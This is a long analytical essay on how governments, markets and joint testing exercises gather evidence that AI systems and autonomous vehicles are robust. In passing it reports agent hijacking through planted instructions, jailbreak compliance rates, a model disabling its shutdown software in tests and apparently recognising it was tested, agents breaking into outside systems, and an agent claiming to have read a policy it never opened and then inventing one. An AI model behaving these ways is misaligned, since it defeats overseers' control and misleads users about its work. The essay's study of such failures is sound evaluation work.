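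The records also have to use the same units. American police data for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo warns that comparing one kind of rate with the other can make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. If one country's regulator counted crashes and another's counted vehicles, adding their figures would cause the same kind of error.

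Even American robotaxi records cannot currently be pooled in this way. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged likely to reach the police, 50 involved vehicles from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies. Nobody outside those companies can turn these counts into crash rates, because only Waymo publishes usable mileage and no national rule requires the others to do so. Reading every crash account by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow, and Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable for that work. Better statistics alone will not supply the missing evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep such data to themselves.

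### Ways to need fewer trials

Critics of this arithmetic object that no sensible engineer relies on operating records alone. Kalra and Paddock agree and recommend simulation, accelerated testing and pilot schemes alongside driving. How much these methods reduce the driving needed depends on assumptions that the tester must justify separately.

Simulation saves miles by leaving out the uneventful ones. Suppose every fatal crash arose from one kind of situation that a car meets once in 10,000 miles. To match the human death rate, the car could have a fatal crash in only about one of every 9,200 such situations. Roughly 27,500 simulated runs without a death would show that it met this standard, and each run would replace 10,000 miles of driving. This saving depends on knowing every dangerous situation and how often it occurs, and on a simulator that reproduces the real world closely enough.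 The National Academies committee lists the difference between simulated and real data as one of the main causes of distribution shift.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a set of past crashes involving only human drivers cannot include the ones that only software would cause.

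Accelerated testing runs the software faster than real time. A thousandfold speed-up would cut 342,000 years to 342 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that fast control systems could be tested this way, because designers of these systems already use most of the computer's capacity and a tester also has to check whether each answer is right. Developers can now rent enough computers to run thousands of copies at once, which weakens the objection about capacity. But every copy needs realistic inputs, so the result again depends on the quality of the simulator.

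A company needs less testing if earlier evidence already gives it some confidence that its system is safe. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, had worked on a reply to Kalra and Paddock about how much driving adds to what a company could already claim. Suppose design reviews and tests justified 90 per cent confidence that a car would almost never kill anyone, with a 10 per cent chance that it was exactly as deadly as a human driver. About 69 million miles without a death would then raise the confidence to 95 per cent, a quarter of the original 275 million. In the aviation case, the same initial confidence would still leave about 85,000 years of testing. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start. That initial confidence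 is difficult to defend for a neural network.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed the most, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written programs that vote on each output once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per output. A tester can check each program at that level with 3 million error-free runs, which take about five weeks. The chance that two programs are wrong together at some point in an hour is about one in a hundred million if they fail independently, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they do not.

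Evidence suggests that separately written programs often do not fail independently. In one experiment, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. In a more reliable system, testing could miss these shared failures. If two versions made the same mistake once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably never see it.

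System-level safeguards lower the reliability that the learned component itself must reach. If a simple separate mechanism, such as an emergency brake with its own sensor, caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the component could fail once in ten million hours instead of once in a billion. The failure-free record needed as evidence would shrink from 342,000 years to about 3,400, which a pooled fleet of 10,000 comparable machines could log in four months. About 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the safeguard worked 99 times in 100, provided that it did not fail in the same conditions as the main system. Cautious behaviour can also be a safeguard. The National Academies committee suggests that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can.

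Together, these methods can provide enough evidence for some claims, especially for a system with a simple, independent backup. But each method replaces operating time with an assumption about scenarios, simulators, prior confidence or independence, and outsiders need to see the evidence for that assumption before they can accept the result.

### Failures that someone chooses

All of these calculations treat failures as accidents that occur at some average rate, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one input in a trillion makes a system fail, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the measured failure rate will be very low. An attacker who can calculate which input it is can still make the system fail every time.

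A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of security. A car with the poisoned sign reader described earlier could drive a billion miles without a failure because nobody had stuck a yellow square on a stop sign along its route. Pooling the records of ten fleets would not help much, since all ten might go equally long without an attack, and an attack that works on one may well work on the others. To combine evidence about security, companies and governments have to share the attacks they have tried, including those that failed, and how much effort and access each attacker had.

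## Why do markets and single governments provide too little of it?

A company that publishes its failure records helps everyone who builds, buys or regulates similar systems, but it alone has to pay engineers to prepare the data, and it gives useful material to competitors and to the lawyers of anyone its product has injured. Companies do have commercial reasons to make robust products, since dangerous ones lose customers and attract lawsuits. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that these reasons also apply to AI companies but appear to be weaker than in other industries.

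### Tests and failure data as public goods

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep people from using. A published test method is close to a pure public good. For example, AutoAttack, a set of attacks that exposed many weak defences, is just as useful to one laboratory when a thousand others run it.

Suppose a library of dangerous driving scenarios would cost $10 million to build and would save each of ten carmakers $3 million in testing. The library is worth $30 million to the industry, but no carmaker will spend $10 million to save $3 million. They could split the cost at $1 million each, but each would save more if the other nine paid. One of them could build the library and sell access, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the scenarios were realistic.

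Releasing failure data can also hurt the company that owns them. Waymo, the only robotaxi company that publishes usable mileage, has a good record. Companies with bad records have more reason to withhold them, so the published records probably make the industry look safer than it is. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents and that a task force work out how to pay for outside audits. Neither is likely to happen on a large scale while each company decides for itself.

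### Buyers who cannot tell robust products from fragile ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose a robust pedestrian detector costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a fragile one costs 40 and is worth 50. If half the detectors on sale are robust and buyers cannot tell which, buyers will pay at most the average value, 75. The maker of the robust detector would lose at least 5 on every sale, so it withdraws. Buyers then expect only fragile detectors and pay at most 50, even though the robust one would have been a better bargain for both sides.

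Buyers of machine-learning software can see its accuracy on ordinary inputs much more easily than its robustness. Bunzel found that robust models are also usually less accurate on unaltered pictures, so a buyer who compares published accuracy scores will tend to choose the less robust product.

Published scores can also overstate a product's performance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, examined a Chinese language model in April 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the developer's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests, some of them not public, put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests beforehand and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up. These tests measured capability,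 for which public benchmarks are plentiful. Buyers have less evidence about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select.

Markets can cope with hidden quality because sellers offer guarantees, build brand names and lose their reputation if a product fails. Reputation works best when failures are frequent and mild enough for buyers to learn from them, and Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see is a poor strategy if a failure could be catastrophic. Guarantees are also less informative for neural networks, because a maker may honestly overestimate a network's robustness and guarantee it, whereas Akerlof's sellers knew which cars were bad. Regulators with the same poor information may be too strict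 with one product and too lenient with another.

### The pressure to release early

Making a system robust takes time, because a company has to collect unusual data and test and repair the system repeatedly. It may also have to accept a less capable product, such as a driverless car with a lower top speed. If being first to market brings a large reward, a company can improve its chances by cutting some of this work. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut their own work. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The companies may end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

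The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede there may not be one. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The race also matters less to a company with a long lead.

Drug companies have much to gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of a failure. A company in a race may even want regulation, provided that it also binds its rivals. Microsoft, for example, called for regulation that would require companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. Competition is therefore compatible with safety if someone sets a minimum standard,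 but it is difficult to find someone who can set it for every competitor.

### When one firm's neglect harms another

A firm's own precautions may protect it only partly if its neighbours take none. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline luggage as an example of this problem. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either.

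AI agents can spread attacks between companies in a similar way. An attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions, an attack that NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, calls agent hijacking. The hijacked agent might then send the attacker's emails to other companies, whose staff and agents have reason to trust the sender.

In a simple example, two firms each face a possible loss of 100. A firm that does not invest in security has a 0.2 chance of suffering the loss through its own failure and exposes the other firm to a 0.3 chance of the same loss. Investing removes the risks a firm creates, but not those it receives from the other. A firm can suffer the loss only once, so if neither invests, each expects to lose 20 through its own failure and 24 through the other's (0.8 × 0.3 × 100), or 44 in total.

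| What the firms do | A's expected cost if security costs 16 | A's expected cost if security costs 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 16 | 22 |
| Only B invests | 20 | 20 |
| Only A invests | 46 | 52 |
| Neither invests | 44 | 44 |

If B invests in security, A gains from investing whenever it costs less than 20, the loss A would otherwise expect. If B does not invest, A gains only when security costs less than 14, because in three cases out of ten B's neglect would cause the loss anyway, so A's precautions are worth only 70 per cent of 20.

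When investing in security costs 16, each firm's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. If both neglect security, neither has a reason to start investing alone, although neglect costs each of them 44 instead of 16. If each could check reliable evidence that the other had invested, both would invest without any threat of punishment. An industry association could arrange this. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required its members to screen their bags and allowed them to refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not.

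If investing cost 22, the same evidence would achieve nothing. Even if A knew that B had invested, A could save 2 by not investing, and B would reason the same way. Each would end up paying 44 instead of 22. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes enforcement. A fine of more than 8 for not investing would make investing the better choice whatever the other firm did. A fine of 5 would be enough only if each firm could also verify that the other had invested, so enforcement can be lighter where assurance is good.

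Public test methods help by lowering the cost of security. If free tools cut it from 22 to 18, the firms need evidence about each other to invest, but they don't need the threat of a fine. If the tools cut it from 16 to 13, each firm will invest without knowing anything about the other.

The incentive can weaken further as more firms are connected. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same figures and ten firms, nine of which do not invest, the tenth would invest in luggage screening at any cost below about 14.7, but in network security only below about 0.8, because the other nine would almost certainly infect it anyway.

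The model pessimistically assumes that a firm's precautions do nothing against its neighbours' failures. A robust agent would ignore at least some of the instructions that a hijacked neighbour sent it. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this model with vaccination, which does protect people against their neighbours' infections. A person has more reason to get vaccinated when fewer neighbours are vaccinated. Robustness probably lies somewhere between luggage screening and vaccination, and nobody has measured where. Firms would underinvest in either case, but in the vaccination case the reason would be that others had already made them safer.

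### Where a national government falls short

Within one country, a government can impose the fine, order both firms to disclose their results, or pay for the tests itself. The government has fewer options if B is abroad.

A government may be unable to examine a product made in another country. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The next day, the European Commission warned that US export controls on the company "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the model by September, but only after Brussels had negotiated for access (The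 New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). If a market as large as the EU has to wait months to test a powerful model, a small country may never be able to test it.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can test one without asking its developer. But it cannot order a foreign developer to repair the model, and it has no practical way to recall the copies already in use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee was arguing for American alternatives, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Regulating AI companies at home can also drive them away, because they can generally relocate easily, as Askell and colleagues note.

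Governments also employ few people who can do the testing. The US centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although many of the leading developers are American. One would expect this with a public good, since American regulators and buyers can read whatever the British publish. But nothing shows that the US government chose the budget for that reason. CAISSI has also had no permanent director for months and has stopped publishing its reports.

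Finally, a government may have a stake in the companies it judges. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include leading evaluations of American and "adversary" systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Two former officials say its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring it more money and attention. Even if the centre's tests are flawless, a regulator in India or Brazil has reason to ask how an institution with these duties would handle a bad result for an American company.

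### What the DeepSeek evaluation found

The same centre produced the best-known official comparison of robustness between products used worldwide. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

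CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of presenting a harmful request so that the model does not refuse it. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8 per cent. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, so many people were building on a product that was much easier to subvert than the alternatives. They could not have learned this from performance scores.

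The Trump administration commissioned the comparison and used it to promote American products. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that a Republican congressman hoped the findings would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. CAISI itself was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that CAISI said its measurements had known methodological limitations and that it was not asserting any model's general superiority.

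CAISI's test method may have widened the gap. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A developer can add filters to its service that a downloaded copy lacks. CAISI's results are therefore a good guide for a business that runs DeepSeek on its own computers, but they may overstate the risk for someone who uses DeepSeek's website.

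Filters alone probably don't explain the difference between 94 and 8 per cent. The centre has also published results unfavourable to American models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found the newer V4 Pro more cost-efficient than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's 2025 models were probably much less secure, but the exact ratios are less certain.

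Those models are now old. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several safety tests. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, which fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

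Fangcun's results show that a group can publish unwelcome findings about a company from its own country. They neither confirm nor refute the 12-fold difference, because Fangcun did not repeat the American hijacking tests. Buyers elsewhere would learn more if both evaluators ran the same tests on the same versions of Chinese and American models.

### How far one country can get alone

An opponent of international agreements could accept all of this and still argue that countries should use the tools they have. Liability, insurance, procurement and the rules of a large market can change a foreign company's behaviour without a treaty, and some have.

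In the two-firm game, if A were liable for the harm its neglect caused B, it would invest whenever security cost less than 50, including in the cases where it cost 16 and 22. Liability can also affect foreign products indirectly. Someone injured by an agent built on Chinese software may be unable to sue the software's developer but can sue the local company that deployed the agent, which gives that company a reason to choose a more robust model.

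Liability works only if a court can establish the cause. Kunreuther and Heal recall that forensic experts needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bomb to its bag. A wrong output from a neural network may be even harder to trace. It can result from an ordinary fault or from interference, and outside suppliers may have labelled the training data or built the original model, as EU Cyber Direct's *No Safety Without Cybersecure AI* points out. Defendants also can't pay more than they have, which weakens liability most for the largest disasters.

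Insurers can demand precautions before they agree to cover a firm, and can pay for tests that no single manufacturer would fund. In 2012 the insurers' research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did badly, and manufacturers redesigned later models to pass. The damage is visible in a photograph, and another car of the same model will crumple in much the same way, but insurers of AI agents have no product that stable to test.

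The two-firm problem also arises when the firms have separate insurers. A's insurer will cut A's premium by only 14 if A invests, because A may still suffer losses from B's neglect. A single insurer for both firms could require both to invest and share the full saving with them, but firms in different countries usually have different insurers.

A government can use its own purchases to reward robustness. According to NIST, the US centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A large buyer with expert testers can check how robust a product is, and other customers benefit if the company sells everyone the same version. But purchasing gives the government no influence over a developer that gives its model away or sells only to private customers. Few countries have both the money and the testers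 to use purchasing this way alone.

The rules of large markets have the most influence beyond their borders. Apple moved the iPhone to the USB-C connector worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline that applied only in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It works when a company needs access to the market and finds one version cheaper than two. Askell and colleagues also cite research showing that competition between regulators can raise standards.

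The EU is now trying to use its market in this way with AI. In October 2026 its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI law covers these incidents, so the attempt may fail. If it succeeds, European officials will get safety evidence about American products without an agreement with Washington.

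Robustness is harder to regulate unilaterally than a charging socket, because an inspector can see a socket but has to test software extensively to learn whether it is robust, and may have to test it again after every update. Companies can also sell different versions of their software in different countries at little extra cost, or withhold a product from a strict market. Unilateral rules are therefore most promising for physical products such as cars and medical devices, which a company sells openly through a local business that has assets to lose. The EU's own legal requirements, discussed later, depend on technical standards that specify what to test.

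These tools do little about a foreign army's software. An army does not need a foreign regulator's approval to use a target-recognition system, and the people it might wrongly attack can seldom sue it. Its government may also hesitate to reveal how it tests the system, because that information could help an enemy defeat the system. Each side could still suffer if the other's system mistook a civilian aircraft for a missile, and neither can reduce that risk by regulating its own companies more strictly.

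## What have governments learned by testing AI systems together?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network) is a group of governments that has been testing AI systems jointly since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Most members take part through an AI safety institute, a government body whose technical staff test advanced models.

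The International Network cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault. Members may have legal powers at home, and the EU's AI Office used its own when it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. For joint tests, the institutes use models they can already obtain. Some are open-weight, and others are closed-weight, which means they run only through a service the developer controls.

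Before the founding meeting in San Francisco, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards a consensus on safety practices, especially companies' frameworks for managing serious risks. The group has kept to the narrower task of agreeing how to measure AI systems. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

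The first joint exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The second, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. The models did well in conversation, and in the best cases about 99 per cent of their answers were safe. But the early exercises also showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the British AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

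### From conversation to agents

In July 2025 the same nine participants tested AI agents in the largest exercise so far. They were more interested in how to test agents than in how these particular models scored. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as tools for reading files or sending email. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did its job and ignored the instruction. The remaining tasks had no attacker but required care. For example, an agent asked to post the tweets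 in a file might find a password in one of them. It passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which made about 1,500 tasks in all. They tested two models on these tasks, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. People graded the runs in each language, as did two other models, known as judges. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, who could still consult them.

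On average, the two agents passed about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The larger model passed 57 per cent in English, its best language. The smaller one passed 24 per cent in English and did best in French, at 35 per cent. Even the highest pass rates for particular kinds of task, about 60 to 70 per cent, were lower than the rate for the weakest category in the February exercise. The two exercises are not strictly comparable because the models and tasks had changed, but the large drop suggests that a model that answers safely in conversation may act unsafely when it has tools.

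An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, so a pass rate of 40 per cent does not mean that the agents did harm in the other 60 per cent of cases. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The score therefore mixes safety with competence, and greater competence can make an agent less safe. Canadian testers found that planted instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English. They attributed this to the models being worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and they expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

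### Small numbers and different graders

Each agent attempted each of the 156 tasks only once in each language. With so few runs, a pass rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The larger model scored 10 points higher in English than in Farsi, which could be partly luck, although the tasks were the same. Its 33-point lead over the smaller model in English is far too large to be luck.

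Graders also differed in how readily they marked a run "not applicable", which they could do if a technical failure made it impossible to judge. Suppose graders in two countries each see 156 runs, of which 60 clearly pass and 20 are doubtful. If graders in one country mark all the doubtful runs "not applicable", the pass rate there is 38 per cent, because those runs still count in the total. If graders in the other country pass half of them, the rate is 45 per cent, although the agents behaved identically. Since different institutes graded different languages, some of the apparent differences between languages may be differences between graders. The French and Canadian chapters of the report give different figures, 60 and 57 per cent, for the larger model's pass rate in English.

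Grading by software would remove that inconsistency, but the judge models were not accurate enough. One model's grades differed from the human graders' in about 23 per cent of cases, and the other's in about 28 per cent. In one task, the judge models classed a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the human graders counted as partial compliance.

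Errors of this size could change a country's conclusions. If a judge wrongly passed 23 runs in every 100 and made no other mistakes, a true pass rate of 40 per cent would come out as 63. The real errors went both ways and partly cancelled out, but not equally in every language. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter, so a comparison that relied on them would make agents look less safe in Mandarin than they were.

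### How settings change a score

The UK led a second strand of the July 2025 exercise, on cybersecurity. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, on two public sets of security tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records. The testers all started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. They then varied one setting at a time to see how much the score changed.

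Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had hit the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had used many of its tokens repeating itself. A more capable model might have made use of the extra tokens, so a limit that barely affects one model's results can lead testers to underestimate another's abilities.

The number of attempts matters because, on about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt. One country might report an average success rate of 30 per cent, while another might count the task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which happens 97 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the average is a better guide to how reliably an agent will do a job,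 while the chance of at least one success is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do with it.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it reduced the success rate of one of the two models, but the published accounts differ on which. Seah and colleagues found in their statistical analysis that Model E's success rate fell, while their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary name Model F. Two other analyses in the full report also point to Model E, so the labels were probably swapped in the summaries. Unlike Model E, Model F was tested with extra settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, which may have protected it from the effects of a high temperature.

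Faults in the test environment may have had a larger effect. A keyword search of the Intercode records found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser outside the test machine.

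These faults could have affected the ranking. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of Intercode attempts and Model F in about 57 per cent. If every failed attempt that showed signs of a fault had succeeded, the rates would have been about 72 and 74 per cent, putting Model F slightly ahead. This assumption is extreme, since many of those attempts would have failed anyway. But two countries could in good faith report different rankings if only one had test machines with a working internet connection.

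### The same test in Korea and Singapore

The Korean and Singaporean institutes later ran a more direct check on whether results carry over from one country to another. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how each institute ran the same 11 scenarios on the same three models, ten times per scenario, in its own test environment. The institutes wanted to know whether an agent would leak sensitive data by mistake during routine jobs, such as registering a new employee or handling a refund, when nobody was attacking it.

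The two institutes also tried to correct weaknesses in the July 2025 exercise. Some agents in that exercise had noticed that they were in a simulation, so the institutes replaced obviously fake email addresses and phone numbers with realistic ones. They also gave the judge model a list of 5 to 15 specific conditions for each task. For example, the judge model checked whether an email disclosed a password, rather than whether it disclosed anything sensitive. Some conditions covered correctness and others covered safety. If an agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked something, the testers marked the safety condition "not applicable" rather than counting it as a success.

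The models in the table are not the ones that had the same letters in July 2025.

| Model | Runs fully correct and safe, Singapore | Same, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Same, Korea | Safety conditions not applicable, Singapore | Same, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed weights) | 39.4% | 8.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| B (larger, open weights) | 13.6% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
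| C (smaller, open weights) | 2.1% | 0% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Model A did everything right in about 40 per cent of Singapore's runs and 8 per cent of Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a task. They had deliberately accepted some of these differences to find out how much they mattered.

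The size of the gap depends on the measure. Model A met 84 per cent of its safety conditions in Singapore and 79 per cent in Korea, a much smaller gap. A run counts as fully correct and safe only if the agent meets every condition that applies, so small differences compound. An agent that meets each of ten independent conditions 90 per cent of the time will meet all ten in 35 per cent of runs. At 80 per cent, it will meet all ten in only 11 per cent of runs.

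The last two columns show why a safety score should be reported with the share of conditions that did not apply. In Korea's runs, Model C met 59.6 per cent of the safety conditions that applied, about the same as Model B. But 82 per cent of Model C's conditions did not apply, because the agent had not got far enough in the task to leak anything. A regulator who saw only the safety score would think the two models equally careful.

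The two institutes' absolute figures differed, but both ranked the models in the same order by the share of fully safe runs. Each also found that its judge model disagreed with people on safety in 18 per cent of the runs checked by hand. They saw similar kinds of failure too. One agent, for example, got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the policy anyway, then made up a new one and followed it. Knowing about such a failure is useful whatever the overall score, because developers can look for it in other products.

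### Written guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is voluntary and is meant for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It turns many of the lessons from the joint exercises into instructions.

On comparability, the guide separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. The scoring should always be the same for every model. The prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to see how models respond to identical treatment, but they may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one may not suit another. Two countries with different aims could both follow this advice and get different results, so the guide also tells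 evaluators to state their aim before they start.

Evaluators who adjust prompts to get a model's best performance should use one set of questions for the adjustments and another for the final score. Otherwise they may get a prompt that works well only on the questions used to adjust it. As a starting point, the guide suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the questions back for the final test.

The guide also lists what to record, including the exact version of the model, the company that ran it, the version of the test software and all the settings. The company matters because nominally the same model can have different abilities when run by different providers, for example if one stores its parameters less precisely to save money. Evaluators should keep the full record of every run and check a sample of the judge model's verdicts against human verdicts. The Korean and Singaporean institutes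 would need these records to trace a gap like theirs to particular differences in set-up.

But the guide leaves out the tests that matter most for robustness. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards. It also excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them, and does not explain how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will give particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance. They also agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but UK AISI reported in February 2026 that nobody had settled on the best way to do this.

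### What the joint tests leave undecided

None of the joint exercises had a pass mark. Nobody has said whether an agent that passes 57 per cent of such tasks is fit to manage a company's email, or what score would be enough.

Buyers cannot use the results to choose a product either, because the institutes identified the models only by letter. Anonymity also makes errors harder to correct. Outsiders could easily settle which model was sensitive to temperature if they knew what Models E and F were. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute advises evaluators to share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. UK AISI describes this as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details that could help attackers or contaminate future tests. A model's name does not obviously fall under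 either exception.

There may be a political reason for using letters instead of names. When the American centre CAISI named DeepSeek in its 2025 comparison, the US Commerce Secretary used the findings to promote American products. Governments with AI companies of their own may find it easier to work together if no company can lose sales as a result. Leaving out the names would be a reasonable compromise for a first exercise on methods, but they will have to be published if the results are to influence what anyone buys.

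The United States is not listed as a participant in the 2025 exercises, but it remains in the group. CAISI wrote the version of Cybench that the testers used in July 2025 and hosted the San Diego meeting that December. The July 2026 guide draws heavily on a CAISI draft. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The United States has therefore helped shape the methods without being named on the joint results. A company could cite this if another member used those results against its product.

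### Would better access settle it?

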